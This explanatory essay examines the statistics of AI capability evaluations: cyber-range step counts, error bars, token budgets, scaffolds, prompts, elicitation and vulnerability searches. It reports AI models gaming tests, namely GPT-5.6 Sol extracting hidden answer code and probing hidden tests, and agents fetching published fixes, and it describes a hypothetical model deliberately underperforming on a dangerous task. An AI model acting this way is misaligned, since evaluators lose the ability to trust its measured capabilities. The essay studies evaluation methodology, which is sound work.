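Step counts can rank models even when none of them finishes the task. Pass/fail scoring gives both Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, zero on The Last Ones, but Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11.

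A small number of runs can also give a rough estimate of a model's chance of finishing all 32 steps, assuming that it is equally likely to get stuck at every step. Over ten runs, Opus 4.6 completed about 160 steps and got stuck ten times, or at about 5.9% of the 170 steps it attempted. Its chance of finishing is then 0.941^32, or about 14%. The table applies this calculation to four models.

| Model | Runs completed | Average steps | Estimated chance of completing, if all steps are equally hard |
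|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | 22 | 37% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 14% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0 of 10 | 11 | 6% |

All four estimates are higher than the share of runs that finished. This would happen if the later steps were harder than the early ones, although with ten runs each it could also be chance.

The assumption of equal difficulty matters most for GLM-5.2. AISI reports that the model kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. If it lacks a skill that the next step requires, its true chance of completing the range is close to zero, whatever the formula gives. AISI adds that step counts don't show whether a model stalled because it lacked the cyber skill or because it couldn't sustain a long piece of work. Some runs may also have stopped because they used up their token budget.

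The 32 steps aren't separate pieces of evidence, either. McFadyen and colleagues explain that the range groups them into 9 milestones and scores progress by milestone, so one breakthrough can add several steps at once. A simple average also gives a reconnaissance step the same weight as the final theft of data, though only the theft does the damage the range is meant to represent.

Averages can also hide large differences between runs. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than the average Opus 4.6 run, so most of the six-step gap between the two models comes from the three complete runs. These figures imply a standard deviation of at least 7 steps between runs, which gives the average of 22 a margin of error of at least 4 or 5 steps.

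Counting steps adds little precision when a model sometimes finishes. Under the equal-difficulty assumption, the interval for Mythos Preview's chance of completing the range is about 13% to 67%, hardly narrower than the 7% to 65% from pass/fail results. The estimate depends mainly on how often the model got stuck, which happened only seven times. Step counts are more useful for comparing models that never finish, especially if each model tends to stop at around the same point in every run.

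### Ten runs at one task are not ten tasks

Most people who read about The Last Ones want to know how well a model attacks networks in general. For that purpose, the range is one task out of all those that AISI might have built. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a larger population, as NIST does when it estimates generalized accuracy. His calculation splits the variance of an average score into two parts. With n tasks and K runs at each:

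variance of the average = (variance between tasks) / n + (run-to-run variance) / (n × K)

Running each task more times reduces the run-to-run variance in the average score but not the variance between tasks. Miller, who works at Anthropic, gives an example in which the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With one run per task, the variance between tasks is then 1/12 and the average run-to-run variance is 1/6. Two runs per task cut the total variance by a third compared with one run, and six cut it by five-ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

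The same figures show that one task reveals little about a whole field. The standard error of the average success rate is 16 percentage points with one run at each of ten tasks, but 32 points with ten runs at one task. Even with unlimited runs at one task, it would be 29 points, the same as with one run at each of three tasks.

Results from real suites can depend on the choice of tasks even more than this. METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, runs each model six times on each task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to the model's 50% time horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

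That pattern puts roughly two-thirds of the variance between tasks. Statisticians call this share the intraclass correlation, ρ. If results come in groups of m, such as m runs at the same task, the variance of the average is larger than for the same number of independent results by a factor of

design effect = 1 + (m - 1) × ρ

With six runs per task (m = 6) and a correlation of 2/3 between runs at the same task (ρ = 2/3), the design effect is about 4.3. Six runs at one task therefore give as much information about the average as one run at each of about 1.4 tasks.

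AISI's suite of short cyber tasks raises the same issue. The 70-task version used for historical comparisons includes only 8 expert-level tasks, with five attempts at each. If a model succeeded in half of those 40 runs, the standard error would be 8 percentage points if all the runs were independent. But if the model solved four of the tasks on every attempt and never solved the other four, there would be only 8 independent results, and the standard error would be 18 points. The right figure lies between these two, and an evaluator can find it by averaging the runs for each task and then calculating the standard error across the tasks.

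### Tasks that share a source

Tasks can also resemble one another, for example when they come from the same software project or use the same simulated network. A model that has trouble with one is then likely to have trouble with the others. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust the usual formula for the correlation within each group of related tasks. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error for Anthropic's models was about three times the ordinary one. On another reading test, RACE-H, it was only 10% larger.

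In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark in which each template has many variants. A small open model's average score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. Treating the problems as independent would have given error bars of about the same width in both cases. With 10 templates, those nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

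The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where Qiu grouped the coding tasks by software project. For a typical system, about 3% of the variance was between projects, compared with about three quarters between templates in GSM-Symbolic. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, which made the result about as precise as one from 26 tasks drawn at random. Neither benchmark tests dangerous capabilities, so evaluators would have to measure the correlation within a cyber or biology suite separately.

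Clustered standard errors are reliable only with a reasonable number of groups. Qiu also tried a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, in this case whole groups at a time. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 templates and 53% of the time with two software projects. With one project, they never contained it, because a single group gives no information about how groups differ.

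Cyber ranges have the same problem. In May AISI had only two, so it left them out of its time-horizon estimates. It also treats comparisons based on its ranges as weaker evidence than those from its larger suite of short tasks. Qiu estimates the correlation from earlier results on other groups and widens the error bars to account for it. This restored coverage to 93–98% for single-attempt scores on the concentrated samples. To do this for cyber ranges, an evaluator would need results from many of them.

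### Error bars on small test sets

Miller generally recommends reporting a 95% interval of the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For n pass/fail results with a success rate of s, the standard error is the square root of s(1 - s)/n. This method relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell-shaped normal distribution.

Ten results are too few for this formula. For Kimi K3's 1 success in 10, it gives an interval from -9% to 29%, while the exact interval is 0.3% to 44.5%. For Opus 4.6's 0 in 10, it gives a standard error of zero and therefore an interval with no width, which would mean that ten failures had proved the model could never succeed.

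The formula does worst at low success rates, which are often the ones that matter in a danger test. If the true success rate is 0.3, a nominal 95% interval from ten runs contains it 84% of the time. If the rate is 0.05, the interval contains it only 40% of the time, mainly because ten runs usually include no successes.

Bowyer and colleagues tested several methods of computing confidence intervals on simulated datasets of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. An ordinary bootstrap also did poorly. If all ten results are failures, for example, every resample is also ten failures, so the interval has zero width.

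A single success rate can be reported with either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a standard formula that works better for small samples. Both give about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10. The exact interval is usually wider than it needs to be, but it guarantees that at least 95% of intervals calculated this way will contain the true rate. The first two are reasonable for comparing products, but an evaluator who must not understate a danger may prefer the exact interval for its guarantee.

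When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small sets of grouped questions, Miller's clustered errors also gave poor coverage. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups did well across sample sizes, but it had an advantage because the simulated data came from the statistical model it assumed. In further simulations where the assumptions about model performance were wrong, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the normal ones.

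Miller's formulas suit much larger tests. In one of his examples, detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 independent questions. That figure assumes that both models answer the same questions and that the analyst compares their scores question by question. This partly cancels out differences in difficulty, because models tend to do badly on the same questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' scores on individual questions. Comparing scores question by question can't help when the whole test is a single cyber range.

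### METR's time horizon for Mythos Preview

Even a suite with hundreds of tasks can be a small sample where it matters most. To estimate a time horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's results on tasks of different lengths:

chance of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. To estimate h, METR needs tasks shorter than h and longer tasks that the model often fails. If the model completes most of the longest tasks, many curves fit the data, and their horizons may be far longer than any task in the suite.

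This had already become a problem with Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The estimate was twice that for GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier, but Lee notes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact. He quotes METR's David Rein, who stresses that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

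In May 2026, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its time horizon chart. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts the result at roughly 16 hours, at the upper edge of what the tasks could measure. On the same day, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current suite of tasks. The result is good evidence that Mythos Preview can do some very long software tasks, but it can't show whether the model's time horizon is nearer 16 hours or several times that.

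AISI had the same difficulty with its cyber tasks, the longest of which takes a human 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even with AISI's tight token limit. More runs of those six tasks would not have shown where the model starts to fail.

Adding long tasks makes estimates more precise. In January 2026, METR (2026) narrowed its confidence intervals by expanding its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increasing the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Within months, models had improved enough to reach the upper limit of what the new suite could measure.

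Uncertainty about the tasks can make the plausible range wider than the statistical interval. In a November 2026 report, METR examined how much faster Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025. An index of benchmark results gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's own estimate was about 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3. One of its concerns was that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement.

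## How prompts, tools, token limits and scoring rules change the result

A confidence interval describes chance variation under one set-up, and changing the set-up can shift the result by more than the interval's width. In July 2026, AISI estimated the length of cyber task that the leading models could complete 80% of the time. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly 14 hours with 50 million (*More compute, more capability*).

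### Token budgets

A token cap affects long tasks much more than short ones. For 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed with the time a skilled human needs. A task that takes a human ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens (a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0). An hour-long task needs millions of tokens. A cap of a few million therefore doesn't affect short tasks but stops many runs at the longest ones, which then count as failures. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields.

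No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, a hundred runs would probably all have failed, and the rule of three would have given an upper limit of 3% for p. That limit would have been correct for the capped set-up but far too low for an attacker who could pay for longer runs.

Evaluators don't need separate runs to test each cap. McFadyen and colleagues gave every run a large budget and recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. For pass/fail tasks, the score at any smaller budget t is then

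score at budget t = (runs that had succeeded by t) / (all runs)

A run that solves its task after 12 million tokens counts as a failure at a budget of 10 million and a success at 50 million. When the same runs supply every point on a curve of success rate against token budget, a rise between two budgets can't be due to luckier runs at the larger one. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, also treats claims about budgets as most credible when they rest on paired comparisons like this. However, a curve built this way can never fall, so it can't show whether running longer makes results worse. The method is also valid only if the model works the same way whatever the cap, and a model told that it has few tokens may try to finish sooner.

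In March 2026, AISI published tests run alongside the security company Irregular. In AISI's tests, models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of between 5 and 6 points per doubling.

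AISI had too few runs to estimate true success rates precisely, so the 8% figure depends partly on luck. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of solving a task within 10 million tokens on each run. About a third of the time, five runs will all fail to solve it within that limit. If one of those runs then succeeds at 20 million tokens, the task will appear to need the larger budget.

In the July results, one recent model's 80% time horizon rose from around 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours with a limit of 50 million. Older models gained less, so the fitted trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A trend that much steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4 months, for example, to 2.5 months. The measured speed of progress therefore depends partly on the token limit, which lowers the newest models' measured horizons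 most because they can attempt the longest tasks.

The 14-hour estimate calls for some caution. In May, AISI's longest task took a human 12 hours. Unless AISI has added longer tasks since then, the estimate extends the fitted curve beyond the data.

### Where more tokens helped little

McFadyen and colleagues compared typical published budgets with much larger ones on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, including FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and HealthBench (clinical reasoning).

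| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve tasks. Tokens still matter on the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%, according to AISI. The small gains on these benchmarks were measured from typical budgets that were already large.

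On HealthBench, by contrast, a token budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. If that is right, a small budget may lower scores less on a written biology test than on a hacking test. But McFadyen and colleagues used only one scaffold, and they say another might have made better use of the tokens on HealthBench.

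The link between budget and performance also varies within cybersecurity. *Beyond Success Rate* found that success on Cybench, a set of offensive tasks, rose with the budget. But on BOTS v1, where agents investigate attacks as defenders, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest while spending less than some other models.

To judge whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

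remaining growth = (score at cap - score at half the cap) / log10(2)

The study calls growth weak if the success rate rises by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still above that threshold at 50 million tokens. However, a single run can decide which side of the threshold a model falls on. Each model had five runs at each of 71 tasks, or 355 in total, so one success between 25 and 50 million tokens gives growth of 0.94 points, just below the threshold, while two give 1.87.

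AISI and Irregular suggest another guide, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at small budgets because few runs succeed, and it rises again at large budgets because much of the money is spent on runs that have already gone wrong. AISI recommends looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success, but success rates can continue to rise beyond that budget, and a well-funded attacker might accept the higher cost.

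Evaluators also have to choose between using their tokens on one long run or several short ones. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same number of tokens across ten runs instead of using them all in one, the chance of at least one success rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. The newest models gained less, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath. On The Last Ones, one run of 100 million tokens might succeed where ten runs of 10 million would presumably all fail.

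*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Their solutions kept improving, but eventually each tenfold increase in tokens brought a smaller gain. Beyond a certain point, starting separate sessions helped more than extending one.

### Scaffolds

Some benchmarks limit running time instead of tokens. One is Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the command-line benchmark that Anthropic used to study infrastructure noise. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that over half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended because time ran out. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI scaffold to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code.

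With the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's basic one. When Buchanan and colleagues made the limits 32 times as long, most of that gap closed. The gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex had mostly made the models faster, which an evaluator could easily have mistaken for greater ability.

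Other comparisons have found similarly large effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in one scaffold, or harness, and 55.4% in another. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified of 33% with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort.

The scaffold's effect may be shrinking as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives a range of 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds, but a narrower range of 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The second range is weak evidence because it covers three scaffolds and mixes two models.

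Most of these comparisons rely on a single run of each combination, so some of the differences could be run-to-run variation. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) addressed this by also rerunning the same model in the same scaffold. It tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold.

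No scaffold was best for every model. On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of the twelve differences between scaffolds were no more than 5 points, judging by their 90% intervals. But Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, apparently because some of its responses hit the output limit and OpenCode didn't let it continue. On the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did 14 points better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. With 45 tasks, a comparison of two scaffolds would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

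Liu and Han also mention an earlier study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. This helps explain why some effects are large and others small, since switching between two well-made scaffolds often changes little, but a missing or faulty part can sharply lower the score. Their own evidence comes mainly from software repair, so it may not apply to a cyber range, where a model must track many machines over a much longer run.

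Two scaffolds may get similar scores while using very different numbers of tokens. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in a scaffold called Pi. Under a tight token cap, the scaffold that uses more tokens could run out first and score lower.

The choice of scaffold can also affect which model looks most dangerous. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly the same models ranked under different scaffolds. Agreement between rankings was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, which tests web browsing. The second estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.58.

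### Prompts

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, treat the systematic effect of a prompt's wording as one term in a simple sum:

score on a question = underlying ability + effect of the wording + random error

A benchmark usually has only one wording of each question, and the same people tend to write all the questions. Their habits may push many scores in the same direction, so adding more questions in the same style won't necessarily cancel the effect. Jo and Wilson suggest writing several versions of each question and treating those versions as one cluster when calculating uncertainty.

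Adding instructions can have a much larger effect than rephrasing a question. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) describes a benchmark of "Skills", files of written guidance that an agent can open when it needs them. Skills raised scores by an average of 51.9 points on healthcare tasks and 4.5 points on software engineering tasks, but lowered them on 16 of the 84 tasks. The paper's own experiment, in offensive cybersecurity, found no benefit. Guidance that helps on average may not help with a particular dangerous task, so evaluators have to test it on that task.

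### Which failures evaluators should fix

In 2024, METR published guidelines on how to treat failures when the aim is to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation. Evaluators first work on a development set of tasks, then measure performance on a separate test set. The guidelines sort failures by how easily someone could fix them:

- Spurious failures have little to do with ability and have an easy fix that works on almost any task. Examples include refusals, a bug that cuts off the instructions and a token limit set too low by mistake. Evaluators should correct these even during the final test.
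- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. Evaluators should try to reduce them on the development set but leave any that appear in the final test.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and may hurt on others. For example, an agent might check its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Evaluators can correct these during the final test, or address them only on the development set.

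METR lets evaluators correct a spurious failure by rerunning the task, continuing from the point where it went wrong, or counting the run as a success. These options can give different results. Suppose a model succeeds in two runs out of ten, refuses in three and makes real mistakes in five. Its raw success rate is 20%. If the refused runs would have succeeded as often as the other seven, rerunning them raises the expected rate to about 29%. Counting them as successes raises it to 50%, which is an upper estimate because the model may still fail when it agrees to try.

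The guidelines also list warning signs. One is widely varying scores on the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten, which could mean that the instructions can reasonably be read in two ways, the agent sometimes crashes or a lucky guess scores well. Another is a much higher score on the development set than on the test set, which suggests that the team has fitted its set-up too closely to the development tasks.

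Under METR's guidelines, evaluators have some discretion over which runs to exclude or repeat, but they must not use it to lower the total score. This rule makes it harder for a developer to hide a capability, but repeating only failed runs can raise the score by luck. METR based the guidelines on its experience with evaluations and described them as informed guesses, because it hadn't yet run a full evaluation this way.

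### Chance inside elicitation

A team can try only a limited number of prompts, tools and training methods, and it may not think of the best one. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluators are better than attackers at finding what a model can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives an example in which evaluators probably would be better, with a hundred full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists, who are likely to be fewer and less skilled.

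Chance also affects which tasks a team uses for training and which for testing. Redwood Research describes a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains the model on five and tests it on the rest. If the model deliberately underperforms on only one of the ten, that task has a 50% chance of being in the test half. If it is, training cannot directly correct the behaviour, and the developer might conclude that the model lacks the skill.

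Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of a task, adds another source of chance. The software uses random numbers to shuffle the training examples and set the starting values of any new parameters, and a number called the seed determines the sequence of random numbers. With a different seed, the same data and method can produce a model that behaves differently. In reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, the seed also influences what the model tries, so the model might find a useful strategy in one training run but not in another.

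The same chance variation in training affects every test of a fine-tuned model. Miller's formula applies with seeds in place of tasks, so more test runs don't reduce the variance between seeds. If training failed to bring out a capability with a third of seeds, a team that trained only once would have a 33% chance of a false negative, even with thousands of test runs. With three independent seeds, the chance of all three failing would be about 4%.

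Repeating an evaluation with several random seeds doesn't correct for a wrong method. Redwood Research points out that training a model to imitate people can lower its performance when it works better in its own way. Agents can work differently from people. For example, on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants.

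### Why the best of many set-ups looks too good

METR's guidelines advise evaluators with several versions of an agent to use the one that performs best. This is sensible, but evaluators shouldn't use the same runs to choose the agent and to calculate its final score.

Suppose a team tests ten prompts with ten runs each, and the model has a 30% chance of success on each run, whichever prompt is used. On average, the best prompt will succeed in 5.3 of its ten runs, and there is an 80% chance that at least one prompt will succeed five times or more. If the team reports the best prompt's score, it will report a success rate of about 53% on average, even though the true rate is 30%.

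After choosing the prompt with the best score, the team should run it again and report only the new runs as its estimate of the prompt's success rate, p. If p is 0.3, the prompt will succeed three times on average in ten new runs, because the luck that raised its first score doesn't carry over. The earlier successes still prove that the model can do the task.

Fresh runs of the chosen prompt don't guarantee that it was the best one to choose. Suppose one of ten prompts has a 50% success rate and the other nine have 30%. After ten runs each, the best prompt comes clearly first only 35% of the time and ties for first another 21%. In the remaining 44% of cases, a weaker prompt beats it. Fresh runs would then accurately estimate the weaker prompt's success rate but understate what the model could do with the best one. A team worried about false negatives could give the top three or four prompts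 more runs before choosing one, and only then make the fresh runs.

The overstatement is smaller on a large benchmark because each score is more precise. If ten equally good set-ups have roughly normal errors, the best score is about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points between rounds on SWE-bench Verified. Choosing the best of ten such set-ups after one round each would therefore add a little over 2 points to the reported score by luck.

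Fresh runs on the same tasks remove only the luck of individual runs. The chosen prompt may also suit those tasks unusually well, and the team can detect this only by testing the prompt on tasks it didn't use to choose it. A single cyber range can't provide such tasks.

### Scoring rules

An automatic scorer can reject correct work. When Buchanan and colleagues checked the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, they found problems in 28. In 57% of those, the instructions and the automatic tests didn't match. One task's tests rejected any solution that didn't preserve a database file byte for byte, a requirement missing from the instructions. After the tasks were repaired, some agents' scores rose by more than 10 points, while the two weakest agents scored slightly lower. On five tasks, the success rate rose from 15% or less to more than 50%, mainly because the tests now accepted valid solutions.

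A scorer can also give wrong answers high scores. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark in which agents retrieve trade records from an unreliable source. Kimi and Claude models both scored 97.5, but a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold handled retries and duplicates itself, and the scorer checked the answer's format but didn't compare the records to the correct ones. An invented set of records got the same score as the real ones.

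Zhang and colleagues then made the models handle those steps and scored the records themselves. The scores of eight models now ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. Neither change alone produced this spread. With the original scaffold, all the models still tied, even under the better scorer.

McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeatedly within a run and counted the run as a success if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, and by 9 when it didn't. Like pass@k, the rule with feedback suits an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked, but counting any correct answer without feedback can exaggerate the model's usefulness. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered results on most benchmarks.

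A strict scoring rule can miss a rare ability. In the same study, the researchers counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five runs, to exclude lucky successes. That rule makes sense for tracking general progress, but in a danger test even one lucky success may matter, and a model with a 20% chance of success per run would fail to meet the standard 74% of the time.

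Evaluators also need a rule for runs in which the model cheats. In Liu and Han's early tests, where agents had web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their runs. The researchers were able to discard those runs and block the internet because they noticed the problem early and could repeat the tests.

In June 2026, METR detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

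METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though the model and the runs were the same. The choice of how to classify attempts matters so much partly because METR has few very long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in its suite take a human 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Reclassifying a few attempts at the longest tasks can therefore change the whole upper part of the fitted curve.

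All three rules have drawbacks. Counting cheating as failure may understate ability, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the work properly. Counting it as success credits the model with long software projects that it never completed, although finding the exploits may be evidence of hacking skill. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. It also biases the result upwards if the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve honestly.

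METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. METR could get the missing data only by closing the loopholes or changing the instructions and then running the tests again. It believes that the wording of the prompt and the task can affect how often a model cheats, so the number of disputed attempts also depends partly on the set-up.

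## When finding a capability depends on a successful search

A model that fails at The Last Ones has missed a route that is known to exist. When evaluators instead ask a model to look for new security flaws in real software, they don't know how many flaws there are or which run will find one. If the search finds nothing, the model may be weak, or the software may have no flaws left to find.

A successful search is also hard to score because evaluators can count the flaws a model found but not the ones it missed. Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, but found 271 of the 423 security flaws that Firefox's developers fixed in April 2026. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that curl offers attackers fewer openings than a browser and that other AI tools had already searched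 curl's code. The difference in counts may therefore reflect the programs more than the model.

### Heelan's search of the Linux kernel

In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan tested OpenAI's o3 model on ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He first checked whether o3 could find a flaw he had already found there by hand. Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes a set-up with no scaffold or tools. He gave the model about 3,300 lines of relevant code, told it what type of flaw to look for and urged it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm.

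In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times. Heelan also counts 66 runs in which o3 concluded there was no flaw, and 28 false alarms. These figures add up to 102, so they can't be an exact breakdown of 100 runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Heelan concludes that o3 was two to three times better. That may be right, but two equally good models would differ by at least this much 21% of the time.

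He then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code that included the same flaw, and it found the flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 3.5% of the time, so the extra code probably made the flaw harder to find.

The number of runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success follows from 1 - (1 - p)^n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 - p)

| Code given to o3 | Runs that found the flaw | Runs needed if p equals the observed rate | Runs needed across the exact 95% interval for p |
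|---|---|---|---|
| 3,300 lines | 8 of 100 | 36 | 19 to 84 |
| 12,000 lines | 1 of 100 | 299 | 54 to about 12,000 |

If each run in the second test had a 1% chance of success, Heelan had a 37% chance of seeing no successes in his 100 runs. Without a success, he would have had little reason to think that o3 could find the flaw in so much code.

While reading the other outputs from the second test, Heelan noticed a report of a similar flaw that he hadn't known about. The flaw was real, and the kernel's developers have since fixed it. An automatic scorer that checked only for the original flaw would have marked the run that found it as a failure.

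The discovery depended on a careful reader as well as a lucky run. Heelan puts the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50. After reading the new report, he went back to the first test and saw that some of o3's answers had described a weakness in his own proposed fix. He admits that with so many false alarms, he might not have read every report closely enough to notice this.

Heelan doesn't say how many runs reported the new flaw. Even a rate calculated from an exact count would probably overstate a run's chance of finding it, because people calculate rates only for flaws that a search has found. Suppose some code has 20 unknown flaws, and each run has a 0.1% chance of finding any particular one. The chance of finding at least one in 100 runs is 86%. A flaw that only one of those runs reports has an apparent rate of 1 in 100, ten times the true rate.

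### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes a much larger search for unknown flaws in widely used software. The researchers put each program and its source code in an isolated container and gave Mythos Preview a short prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model could read the code, run the program and test its ideas.

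To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the researchers assigned each run a different file. They had Claude rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, then started with the highest-rated files. At the end, another copy of Mythos Preview judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

About a thousand runs searching for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total. They produced several dozen findings besides the most serious one, a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have identified that run in advance. Someone who wanted a similar result would have to budget for the whole search.

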